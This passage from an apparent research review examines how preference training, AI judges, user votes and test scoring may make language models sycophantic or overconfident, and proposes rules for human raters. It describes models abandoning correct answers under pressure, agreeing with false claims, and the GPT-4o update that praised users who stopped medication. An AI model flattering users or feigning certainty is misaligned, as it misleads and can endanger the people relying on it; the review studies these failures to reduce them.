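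The two studies' results probably differ partly because Yao and colleagues' models defended correct answers they had chosen, while Huang and Cai's models had to defend a verdict the researchers had supplied, whether or not it was right. A pretrained model may give up such a verdict more easily.

Preference training may also change which questions a model gives way on, even if it barely changes how often the model gives way on average. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to predict where user pressure would most affect the released Instruct model. After they accounted for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure, pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error. The checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning removed 53%, and the one from after preference training removed 92%. This increase is partly expected, since later checkpoints are closer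 to the released model. But the average could still stay stable while a model becomes better at defending some facts and worse at defending others.

### Learning from example answers

Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. One was *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues' test of how far answers protect a user's self-image. On that test, nearly all of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning:

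| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

The models also saw roughly 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. But human raters may still have influenced the models indirectly. Many of the example answers were written by AI models that had been through preference training themselves, so a new model could pick up raters' tastes by imitating those answers. In a first check, Yang and colleagues found that a dataset of human preferences activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy less than the other training data did, but this doesn't rule out an indirect influence.

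The changes Yang and colleagues measured at the preference stage can't show how much human preferences contributed either. As Blank and colleagues explain, an AI judge produced the preference data for Tülu 3 and about half of the data for OLMo 3. Most of the rest of OLMo 3's data came from a rule that always picked the larger model's answer.

Blank and colleagues' experiments suggest how human raters could cause sycophancy even if they don't prefer agreement. Training a model to imitate the winning answers, without comparing them with the losing ones, increased sycophancy less than half as much as preference training did. Training on comparisons seems to exaggerate any differences between the model that wrote the winning answers and the one that wrote the losing answers. If human raters chose a stronger model's answers because they were better written, and that model also gave in to users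 more often, the new model might learn to do both.

Training a model to be friendly can have a similar side effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points higher.

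To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below those of the original models to 3 points above. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

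No rater chose between answers in this experiment, so training on preferences isn't necessary to increase sycophancy. But all five models had already been trained as assistants, and may have learned from earlier preference data to associate warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause. Another is that kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversations. Repeating the experiment on pretrained models would help distinguish these explanations.

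### AI judges

An AI judge usually grades answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meaning rubric could make a model sycophantic. From 3,602 values, they deliberately picked 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

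The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on each rubric and on a paired rubric that stressed the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for the second, a difference of 2.95 points. The rate with a neutral rubric was 37.89%, so stressing these values added about two points. The first rubric produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10.

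When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that a kind-sounding rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often developers' rubrics do.

AI judges may also have different preferences from human raters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three AI models judge 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged on Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. The researchers identified differences between the answers with the method that Movva and colleagues had used on human ratings.

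All three AI judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people leaned towards the latter. The judges were also at least seven points more favourable than people to answers that stressed emotions and empathy instead of personal growth and resilience. Replacing human raters with these judges could therefore make a model's answers less open to uncertainty and more emotionally supportive.

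That doesn't mean it would be more overconfident or more sycophantic, because a concrete plan can include doubts and an empathetic answer can correct the user. Wedgwood and colleagues also removed questions with one correct answer, so they did not test how the judges treat a hedged answer to a question like "What is the capital of Australia?" In Li and colleagues' study, an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave much more weight than human voters did to whether an answer corrected the user's mistake.

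### ChatGPT users' votes

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw days later. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the votes had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

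An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while the votes score agreement 0.5 higher than the correction. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.22. If its weight falls to 60%, agreement leads by 0.02, so the model has an incentive to agree even though neither signal has changed.

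OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

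The testers and the users both gave human feedback, but they noticed different things. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour and spent a long time with each new model. A user giving a thumbs-up may have been reacting to a single pleasant answer. Human feedback can therefore discourage sycophancy as well as encourage it, depending on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

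The case is good evidence that user votes can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the votes, so we don't know how much of the change the votes caused.

### Information about the user

Giving a model personal information about the user can make it more sycophantic without any further training. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages written to elicit sycophancy, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding a profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model became more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

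A profile of someone else made little difference to inappropriate agreement, and a long conversation about mathematics and science reduced it by 1.45 points. So the matching profile's effect didn't come just from adding more text. But when that conversation came between the matching profile and the user's message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added context.

Each model had the same training whether or not it saw the profile, so the profile was the immediate cause of the difference. Human raters may still have influenced how the models used it. For example, if raters reward answers that fit what users have said about themselves, training could teach a model to adapt its factual claims as well as its advice. The users in the study were synthetic, so the figures don't show how much a real assistant's memory increases sycophancy.

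OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Overconfidence can come from a scoring rule that involves no human preference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing better than admitting ignorance.

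"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower on its grading scale than a fairly good answer containing false statements. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their test scores may therefore select one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and taking away points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should output "I don't know" instead.

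The paper proves that guessing gets a higher expected score under ordinary grading. It doesn't compare models trained under different grading rules, so it doesn't measure how much this has affected any model.

Pretrained models also make false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated pretrained model would make some errors even if its training text had none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Such a model can still accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

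Yao and colleagues found a similar change in open models. The released versions typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 89% and 100%, well above their accuracy. Human raters can't be the whole explanation, because the models' confidence in their answers was already rising during supervised fine-tuning. These studies also measured internal probabilities rather than how confidently the answers were worded.

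Training without human raters can increase sycophancy too. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 became 11.7 points more likely to side with users' opinions during its final training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training had added 2.2 points.

### Which steps do experiments support?

For human raters to cause overconfidence or sycophancy, they have to favour answers that show it, a reward model has to learn that preference, and training on the reward has to change the model's behaviour. Experiments partly support each step, but no published experiment has followed the same human preferences through all three.

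Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the first step for agreement, and experiments by Hosking and colleagues support it for a dislike of caution. Existing preference datasets provide only correlational evidence, because the preferred answers also differed from the rejected ones in other ways.

For the second step, Leng and colleagues and Fein and colleagues showed that reward models have these biases, but not that the models learned them from human raters. To show that, researchers would have to change the human labels, retrain the reward model, and see whether the bias changed.

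The third step has strong support. By changing the reward, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed how sycophantic their models were, and Leng and colleagues changed how well calibrated theirs were. The best-of-N test in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also supports this step. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges, and Leng and colleagues made their own corrections to the reward, so neither result measures how much sycophancy or overconfidence ordinary human ratings cause.

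An experiment could isolate the raters' contribution by keeping the pairs of answers fixed and changing only the labels. Researchers would start with a model trained on examples written by people, to limit the influence of earlier preference training. They would collect ordinary human labels on a set of answer pairs and make two altered copies. In one copy, experts would reverse the label wherever a rater had chosen false agreement over a correction, or a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one. In the other, the labels would be random. The researchers would then train identical copies of the model on each of the three sets, repeat the training several times, and test the resulting models with users who are right and users who are wrong.

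Suppose the starting model abandons 10% of its correct answers when challenged. After training, the rate is 30% with the original labels, 22% with the corrected ones and 12% with the random ones. Of the 20-point increase with the original labels, about 8 points would come from raters' choices of false or overconfident answers. About 10 would come from other patterns in their choices, such as a preference for a stronger model's writing, and 2 from the training process. If the original and corrected labels produced the same rate, raters' mistakes about agreement and confidence would not be the cause, even if their labels still made the model more sycophantic.

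To separate the two preferences, the researchers could correct the labels for agreement and confidence in different copies.

Even then, the result would apply only to that mixture of training. In the invented ChatGPT example, the model comes to favour agreement only when user votes have enough weight relative to the main signal. Either removing the votes or strengthening the main signal would solve the problem. The share of the behaviour that comes from human raters can therefore differ between models.

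## What should annotation guidelines tell raters to reward?

Developers can decide what to ask raters to reward, even though they can't control what raters know. Few of the instructions for preference data are public, but Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. Even so, developers often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

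### Instructions for raters and descriptions of the model

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave examples of each, and published part of these instructions. Bai and colleagues gave the HH-RLHF crowdworkers much less guidance. Community Alignment's annotators chose the answer they personally preferred.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wrote detailed scoring rules for GPT-4, rather than for people, to rate the answers in the dataset they describe in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to explain its scores.

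OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave. When OpenAI first published the Spec in May 2024, it intended the document partly as guidance for data labelers. By the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described everything after the overview as direct instructions to the model. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the constitution as a detailed description of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and a crucial part of training.

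Guidelines have no effect on raters who never see them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but most of the users whose votes helped train the update had probably never read it.

| Document | Written for | On certainty | On disagreeing with the user |
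|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT instructions | Labelers | Reward humility | Refute a question's false premise |
| HH-RLHF guidance | Crowdworkers | Left to the worker | Left to the worker, except that lying isn't helpful |
| Community Alignment protocol | Annotators | Left to the annotator | Left to the annotator |
| UltraFeedback honesty scale | AI judge | Confidence should match correctness | No specific guidance |
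| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Be truthful about uncertainty | Don't just seek approval, but leave users' choices to them |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Be calibrated | Be diplomatic without being dishonest |

### Where the documents leave the conflict open

Bai and colleagues asked workers for the "more helpful and honest" reply without ranking the two qualities. One worker might find a firm answer more helpful and another a tactful one, and both would be following the instructions.

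Ouyang and colleagues ranked their aims differently for training and evaluation. Labelers put helpfulness first when they judged training data. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, although a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. One of their examples deals with certainty: if someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, rather than "It's not clear".

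They also told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected this was partly why the trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions with a fairly clear answer. People who write guidelines that reward humility need to specify when it is appropriate.

The UltraFeedback honesty scale does this by comparing an answer's confidence with its correctness. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, print a version of the scale that they used with newer AI judges. It treats an answer that expresses no uncertainty as confident. Applied to the user who insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, it gives these scores:

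| Reply | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Firm correction | 5 |
| Hedged correction | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 3 |
| Hedged agreement | 2 |
| Firm agreement | 1 |

OpenAI's first Model Spec ranked these kinds of answer in the same order, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. That order is right for Canberra, but the scores have a flaw when the model is less sure. If its answer has probability p of being right, a firm answer scores 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average, and a hedged one scores 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. "I don't know" always scores 3.

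All three answers average 3 when p is 50%. The firm answer does best above that and "I don't know" does best below it, so a hedged answer is never the best choice. At 70%, for example, a firm answer averages 3.8 and a hedged one 3.4. Training on this scale would therefore teach a model to sound certain when it is only fairly sure.

Lowering the score for a firm wrong answer from 1 to −1 would make hedging the best choice when the chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. The published scale partly avoids the problem in longer answers, because an answer can still score 5 if it says exactly where it may be wrong.

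The scale also requires the judge to identify the right answer. Cui and colleagues assessed honesty only on questions from two sources that came with reference answers. Melikidze and colleagues' template includes only the prompt and the answer being scored, so a judge that treated Sydney as the right answer would reverse the scores.

According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 Model Spec made "Don't be sycophantic" a user-level rule, which users have to override explicitly. It made "Express uncertainty" only a guideline, which the context alone can override.

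Suppose a novelist asks, "Is it ready to send to publishers? Yes or no, please." The request implicitly waives the guideline about uncertainty, but not the rule against flattery. An unsure model still has to decide whether "yes" is a reasonable short answer or a flattering guess. The levels identify which default the user has switched off, but not how sure the model should sound.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current Spec on 29 October 2026. The Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

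Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that these values often conflict. He quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, while one that privately decides what they really want substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise things the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide.

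This works well for decisions, such as whether to send an angry email. It doesn't apply to facts, such as the capital of Australia, which the user can't decide. Other parts of the Spec cover factual disagreements. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant was not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, and an August 2026 update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

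Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which puts honesty above tact. Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules of action. A rater with three minutes for each pair of answers probably needs something closer to a rule.

### A rule for raters

The following rule is a synthesis of these documents and the evidence on raters, not any developer's policy. The model should be as confident as the evidence warrants and change its answer only when it has a reason to. It should defer to users on their own tastes, goals and choices. Raters should score courtesy separately from content.

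| What is at issue | Reward content that... | Reward confidence that... |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, and the user objects without a reason | keeps the answer if it survives a second check | stays where the evidence puts it |
| A fact, and the user gives a reason | addresses the reason and changes as far as it justifies | takes the reason into account |
| A fact that the available evidence can't settle | separates knowledge from guesswork | says exactly what is in doubt |
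| A moral question on which people differ | treats both sides fairly, whichever one the user takes | is firm about the facts and open about the verdict |
| The user's own taste, goal or choice | follows it, and mentions important facts the user may have missed | is firm about those facts only |

A reason for the model to change its answer can be an argument, a source, information the model lacked, or a sign that the user is in a position to know. It can also be an error the model finds when it checks its own answer, but the user's displeasure doesn't count as a reason.

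"Evidence" here means what a careful person could find out. Raters can judge whether the evidence for Canberra justifies an answer without hedging, even though they can't see a model's internal probabilities or tell from one answer whether the model is well calibrated.

Courtesy needs its own score because a single overall score can't show whether a correction lost for being wrong or for being rude. But averaging the two scores would hide that difference again. A curt correction that gets 5 for content and 1 for courtesy would average 3, the same as a warm agreement with the Sydney user that might get 1 for content and 5 for courtesy. Developers could instead use the courtesy score only to choose between replies with equally good content.

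### The four Canberra replies

The user who says Sydney is the capital has given no reason, and a second check confirms that it is Canberra, so the firm correction is best. The hedged correction is second because it names the right city but understates the evidence. Hedged agreement is worse, and firm agreement is worst because it is wrong and expresses certainty.

Whenever one answer corrects a user's mistake and the other agrees with it, raters should prefer the correction. A rater who follows this rule no longer has to weigh firmness against deference, because neither counts in an answer's favour by itself. If both answers correct the mistake, raters should prefer the more courteous one, choosing "It's Canberra. Many people guess Sydney because it's the largest city" over "No. As I already told you, it's Canberra."

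A firm correction isn't always best, however. If the same user had objected to the model's date for a poorly documented battle, and historians favoured that date without being sure of it, raters should prefer the hedged correction to the firm one. Raters therefore need examples of both cases, or they may learn to always favour firm corrections.

### Harder cases

Sometimes the user objects and is right. If the assistant has said "Sydney" and the user replies "No, it's Canberra", the best reply agrees firmly and corrects the error: "You're right, it's Canberra. I was wrong." The user gave no reason, but the assistant can find one by rechecking the facts. Raters should not reward the assistant for keeping its original answer here, or mark it down for yielding. They also shouldn't prefer three sentences of apology to one.

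An expert may object without explaining. Suppose a user writes, "I'm a pharmacist, and that dose is wrong." Being a pharmacist is evidence, even without an argument. If the model was 90% sure of the dose, and pharmacists who object in such cases are right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), so its confidence should fall to about 69%. If it was only 60% sure to begin with, its confidence should fall to 27%, and it should change its answer. (This assumes that there are only two possible doses and that the model and the pharmacist make independent mistakes.)

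The model also can't verify that the user is a pharmacist, so its confidence should fall somewhat less. Raters can't calculate this for every pair, but they can recognise the kind of reply it supports. In a good reply, the model says that the objection makes it less sure, asks what the user thinks the dose should be, and recommends checking an official source before anyone takes the drug. Replying "You're right, I apologise" or just repeating the dose ignores part of the evidence.

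Raters may have strong views on a contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. As a safeguard, they can imagine that the user had taken the opposite side. If a vegetarian reads that eating meat is indefensible and a farmer reads that it is perfectly natural, each may be pleased with the reply, but the model is adapting its verdict to the user. Developers could test for this by giving different raters the same question with the user's stance reversed.

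The Spec has a similar aim. Its February 2025 version included user-level rules to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum. Raters still have to recognise when a question is not really contested. For example, someone who has emptied a friend's bank account and asks for reassurance should not get a balanced survey of views on theft.

Distress makes it easier to confuse sympathy with agreement. A user might write that their sister ruined their wedding on purpose, and ask for help with a message cutting off all contact. The reply can be firm about the user's pain, which the user knows better than anyone, but should stay tentative about the sister's motives because the model has heard only one account. The user gets to decide whether to stay in touch, so a good reply would help with the message and perhaps suggest waiting a day before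 sending it.

"I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" should therefore raise the courtesy score without affecting the content score, while "she clearly set out to hurt you" should lower the content score. Raters also should not reward replies that interrogate the user. If the account suggests the user is in danger, the reply should take that possibility seriously without waiting for proof.

A sympathetic reply can also endorse a dangerous decision. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes Reddit users' reports that ChatGPT had cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication, with lines such as "I am so proud of you." Patients can generally choose whether to take a medicine, but a reply can still be right or wrong about the effects of stopping suddenly. A rater should reward a reply that states the risks plainly and urges the user to talk to their prescriber, even if the other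 reply sounds kinder.

Finally, a rater may be unable to check a claim, such as what an obscure tax rule allows. A reply that shows its reasoning or cites a source gives the rater something to examine. But some of Bai and colleagues' workers preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, so a citation should count only if the rater has opened it. If the rater still can't check the claim, they need a way to say "I can't tell".

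Without that option, raters are likely to fall back on tone. For example, raters might compare 1,000 pairs of replies, one firm and one hedged, where the firm reply is right as often as the hedged one. They can check 700 of these pairs, and they choose the firm reply in half of those. If they choose it in 60% of the 300 pairs they can't check, firm replies win 530 comparisons in total, and a reward model can learn to prefer firmness from the pairs that raters couldn't check.

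Dropping those pairs removes this bias but leaves the reward model with no examples from difficult subjects, so it would have to generalise from easier questions, where firm answers are more often appropriate. Sending the pairs to specialists would be better, though more expensive.

### Objections to guidelines

Much of this assumes that raters can tell what is true. A rater who is certain that Australia's capital is Sydney won't choose "I can't tell", and will in good faith mark down a response that firmly corrects this belief. Asking raters to compare confidence with evidence may make this worse, because the instruction would seem to justify the low rating.

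It is best to give raters a way to check facts as well as a rule. Developers can supply reference answers, as Cui and colleagues did for their AI judge, or require raters to look up any fact the user and the model disagree about. Disputed claims are easy to spot, whereas a rater may not think to check an error that nobody has questioned. Raters will still miss some errors, especially where the reference answer is wrong or missing, so developers also have to check the ratings.

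Longer rules also take more time, and raters can disagree about each new distinction. For example, a rater might reasonably be unsure whether a career choice is a matter of taste or of fact. Lambert puts the price of one of the smaller data contracts, which might run for six weeks, at about $500,000. Teams spend part of the first weeks agreeing on what the buyer wants, and they expect to throw out more of the early data than of the later data.

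The extra cost is smaller if raters use the table only where the user has made a disputed claim. If one pair in five needs three more minutes, 10,000 pairs take another 100 hours. The median worker in Hosking and colleagues' study earned £13 an hour, though specialists would cost more. At that rate, the extra time costs £1,300, compared with £6,500 if every pair needed it.

Raters already disagree about what "helpful" means, and a short instruction only hides the disagreement. Experiments would have to show whether a clearer rule makes their ratings more consistent, and much may depend on the examples that go with it. Mowshowitz criticises many of the current Spec's new examples because their answers are overdetermined and so teach little about difficult cases. Raters have little need for an example in which a user insists that two and two make five, and would learn more from the pharmacist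 example.

The most difficult objection is that guidelines impose the developer's view of when users deserve deference. Someone at the company has to decide which facts are settled, which moral questions are open and which choices belong to the user. People from different countries or religions will decide these things differently. A developer might also classify awkward criticism of its own products as an unsupported claim.

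Vague guidelines would pass this influence to the raters, and a few prolific workers may do most of the rating, as they did at one stage of Bai and colleagues' project. Their views also shape the model, but outsiders cannot read or challenge them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how models should behave, and the same argument applies to the instructions that raters receive. A developer could publish these instructions, have people from several countries help decide what to reward, and record where they disagreed.

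Some disagreements will remain even then. Suppose a cancer patient tells the model they have decided to refuse chemotherapy and follow a special diet instead. Under the rule, the model would state the evidence on survival once, firmly, and leave the decision to the patient. Some raters will think respect requires the model to say nothing about survival unless the patient asks. Others will think it should keep trying to change the patient's mind. Raters can all follow the guideline and choose the same reply while still disagreeing about whether it is the right one.

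## Do better guidelines or corrected rewards work?

A guideline improves preference data only if it changes which replies raters choose. The closest experiments on this used a simple video game instead of text. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

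People can judge such a route by the points it collects or by how good the driving decisions are. A route that turns aside for a coin may collect more points than one that heads straight for the destination, but leave the vehicle further away. The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other:

| Intervention | People per group | Moved towards the points rule? | Moved towards the decisions rule? |
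|---|---|---|---|
| Show each route's value under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | Slightly, perhaps by chance |

Showing the values isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate them wouldn't need raters. Changing the question is easy, but it can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a rule the researchers weren't aiming for.

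Following a rule also didn't guarantee a better result. People who had learned the points rule followed it closely, but the rewards an algorithm learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

These results may not carry over to judging text. The participants had learned exactly how the game awarded points, whereas a rater may not know whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney. The new game is the best comparison, because raters who practise on the Canberra example will also move on to unfamiliar subjects, such as medicines and novels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the decisions rule didn't transfer because calculating it tired people, and a decision table with five kinds of case might tire raters too.

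### Have researchers tested instructions about sycophancy or doubt?

There seems to be no published experiment that gave some raters instructions about sycophancy or uncertainty, withheld them from others, and compared their choices.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) comes closest to testing better guidelines. Three annotators used a written rubric to label 48 conversations. They decided whether the user had given a cue, such as an opinion, whether the reply had shifted towards it, and whether the shift had made the reply worse. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final label 86% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These annotators applied the definition of sycophancy fairly consistently, but two of the three had helped write the paper, so other raters might not. The result also doesn't show that the definition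 would change which of two replies an ordinary rater prefers.

The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had instructions to pay close attention to content and justify their ratings in detail, and they chose sycophantic answers about half the time. They all received the same instructions, so we can't tell whether the instructions made any difference.

A direct test would give two random groups of raters the same pairs of replies, including some where the user is right, and show only one group the guideline. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 65% in how often raters choose the better reply, each group would have to make almost 1,500 independent choices, compared with the 500 made by each group that learned a rule in the driving game.

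Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined a sample of HH-RLHF in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Among the pairs their annotators disagreed about, they attributed 29% of the problems to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. Guidelines with clear rules and examples could reduce both. But when annotators agreed that both replies were bad, it was usually because both contained harmful suggestions (39%) or false or irrelevant information (36%). A better rule for choosing between the replies would not have helped those raters, who needed a way to reject both.

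### How stable are raters' choices?

Raters may not remember which response they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain each choice on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

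One participant chose a response that explained the "morning star" as the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet. They praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

The 91% result makes written explanations weak evidence of why a rater chose a reply, so a developer who reads them to check whether raters follow a guideline could be misled. But it isn't an error rate for preference labels, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary annotation. Participants also saw only one response on the explanation page, and someone can choose carefully between two unfamiliar texts and then forget which one they picked. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose. For example, a rater could look up Australia's capital and write it down before seeing the two replies.

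Raters can also score the same reply very differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had scored. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A guideline could help by explaining when neutrality is appropriate, but it can't give someone a real preference about a greeting. The researchers attributed 25 of 44 large score differences on identical exchanges to the lack of a real preference, and 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot.

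A developer could remove the most inconsistent raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether this improves a reward model. Doing so also wouldn't remove a rater who consistently believes that Australia's capital is Sydney.

The usual accuracy checks may not reveal whether the labels have improved. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies, and reversing about 33% did the same for a larger model. A guideline that corrected one label in ten might therefore barely change accuracy, so a developer should also test the reward model on replies known to be right or wrong.

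Labeling mistakes do more damage on close calls than on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the choice was closest, the small model changed which reply it preferred in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest labels were reversed. If raters find it hard to choose between a firm correction and a polite agreement, their mistakes on those pairs could have a disproportionately large effect.

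AI judges have a similar weakness. When Wu put explicit social pressure on AI judges to change their choices, the median judge did so 91% of the time. A judge scoring replies alone wouldn't face that pressure, but it may still read a conversation in which a user insists on something false.

### What do agreement checks miss?

Raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could make raters prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of ratings come from raters affected this way, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating reply. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the group as a whole would choose that reply 53% of the time. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove this three-point bias.

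Developers often check data quality by measuring how often raters agree, but a shared bias also raises agreement, so data can look more reliable as they become more biased. If each rater has a 53% chance of choosing the validating reply, two raters agree 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% without the bias. If that chance rose to 70%, they would agree 58% of the time.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

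All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit the data, but have no data from raters showing that the bias exists. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

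Developers can't judge a guideline only by how often raters agree, because raters will also agree more often if they all follow a bad rule, such as "always prefer the firmer reply". Developers also need test pairs with known answers, including cases where the user is right and cases where doubt is appropriate.

### Separate scores

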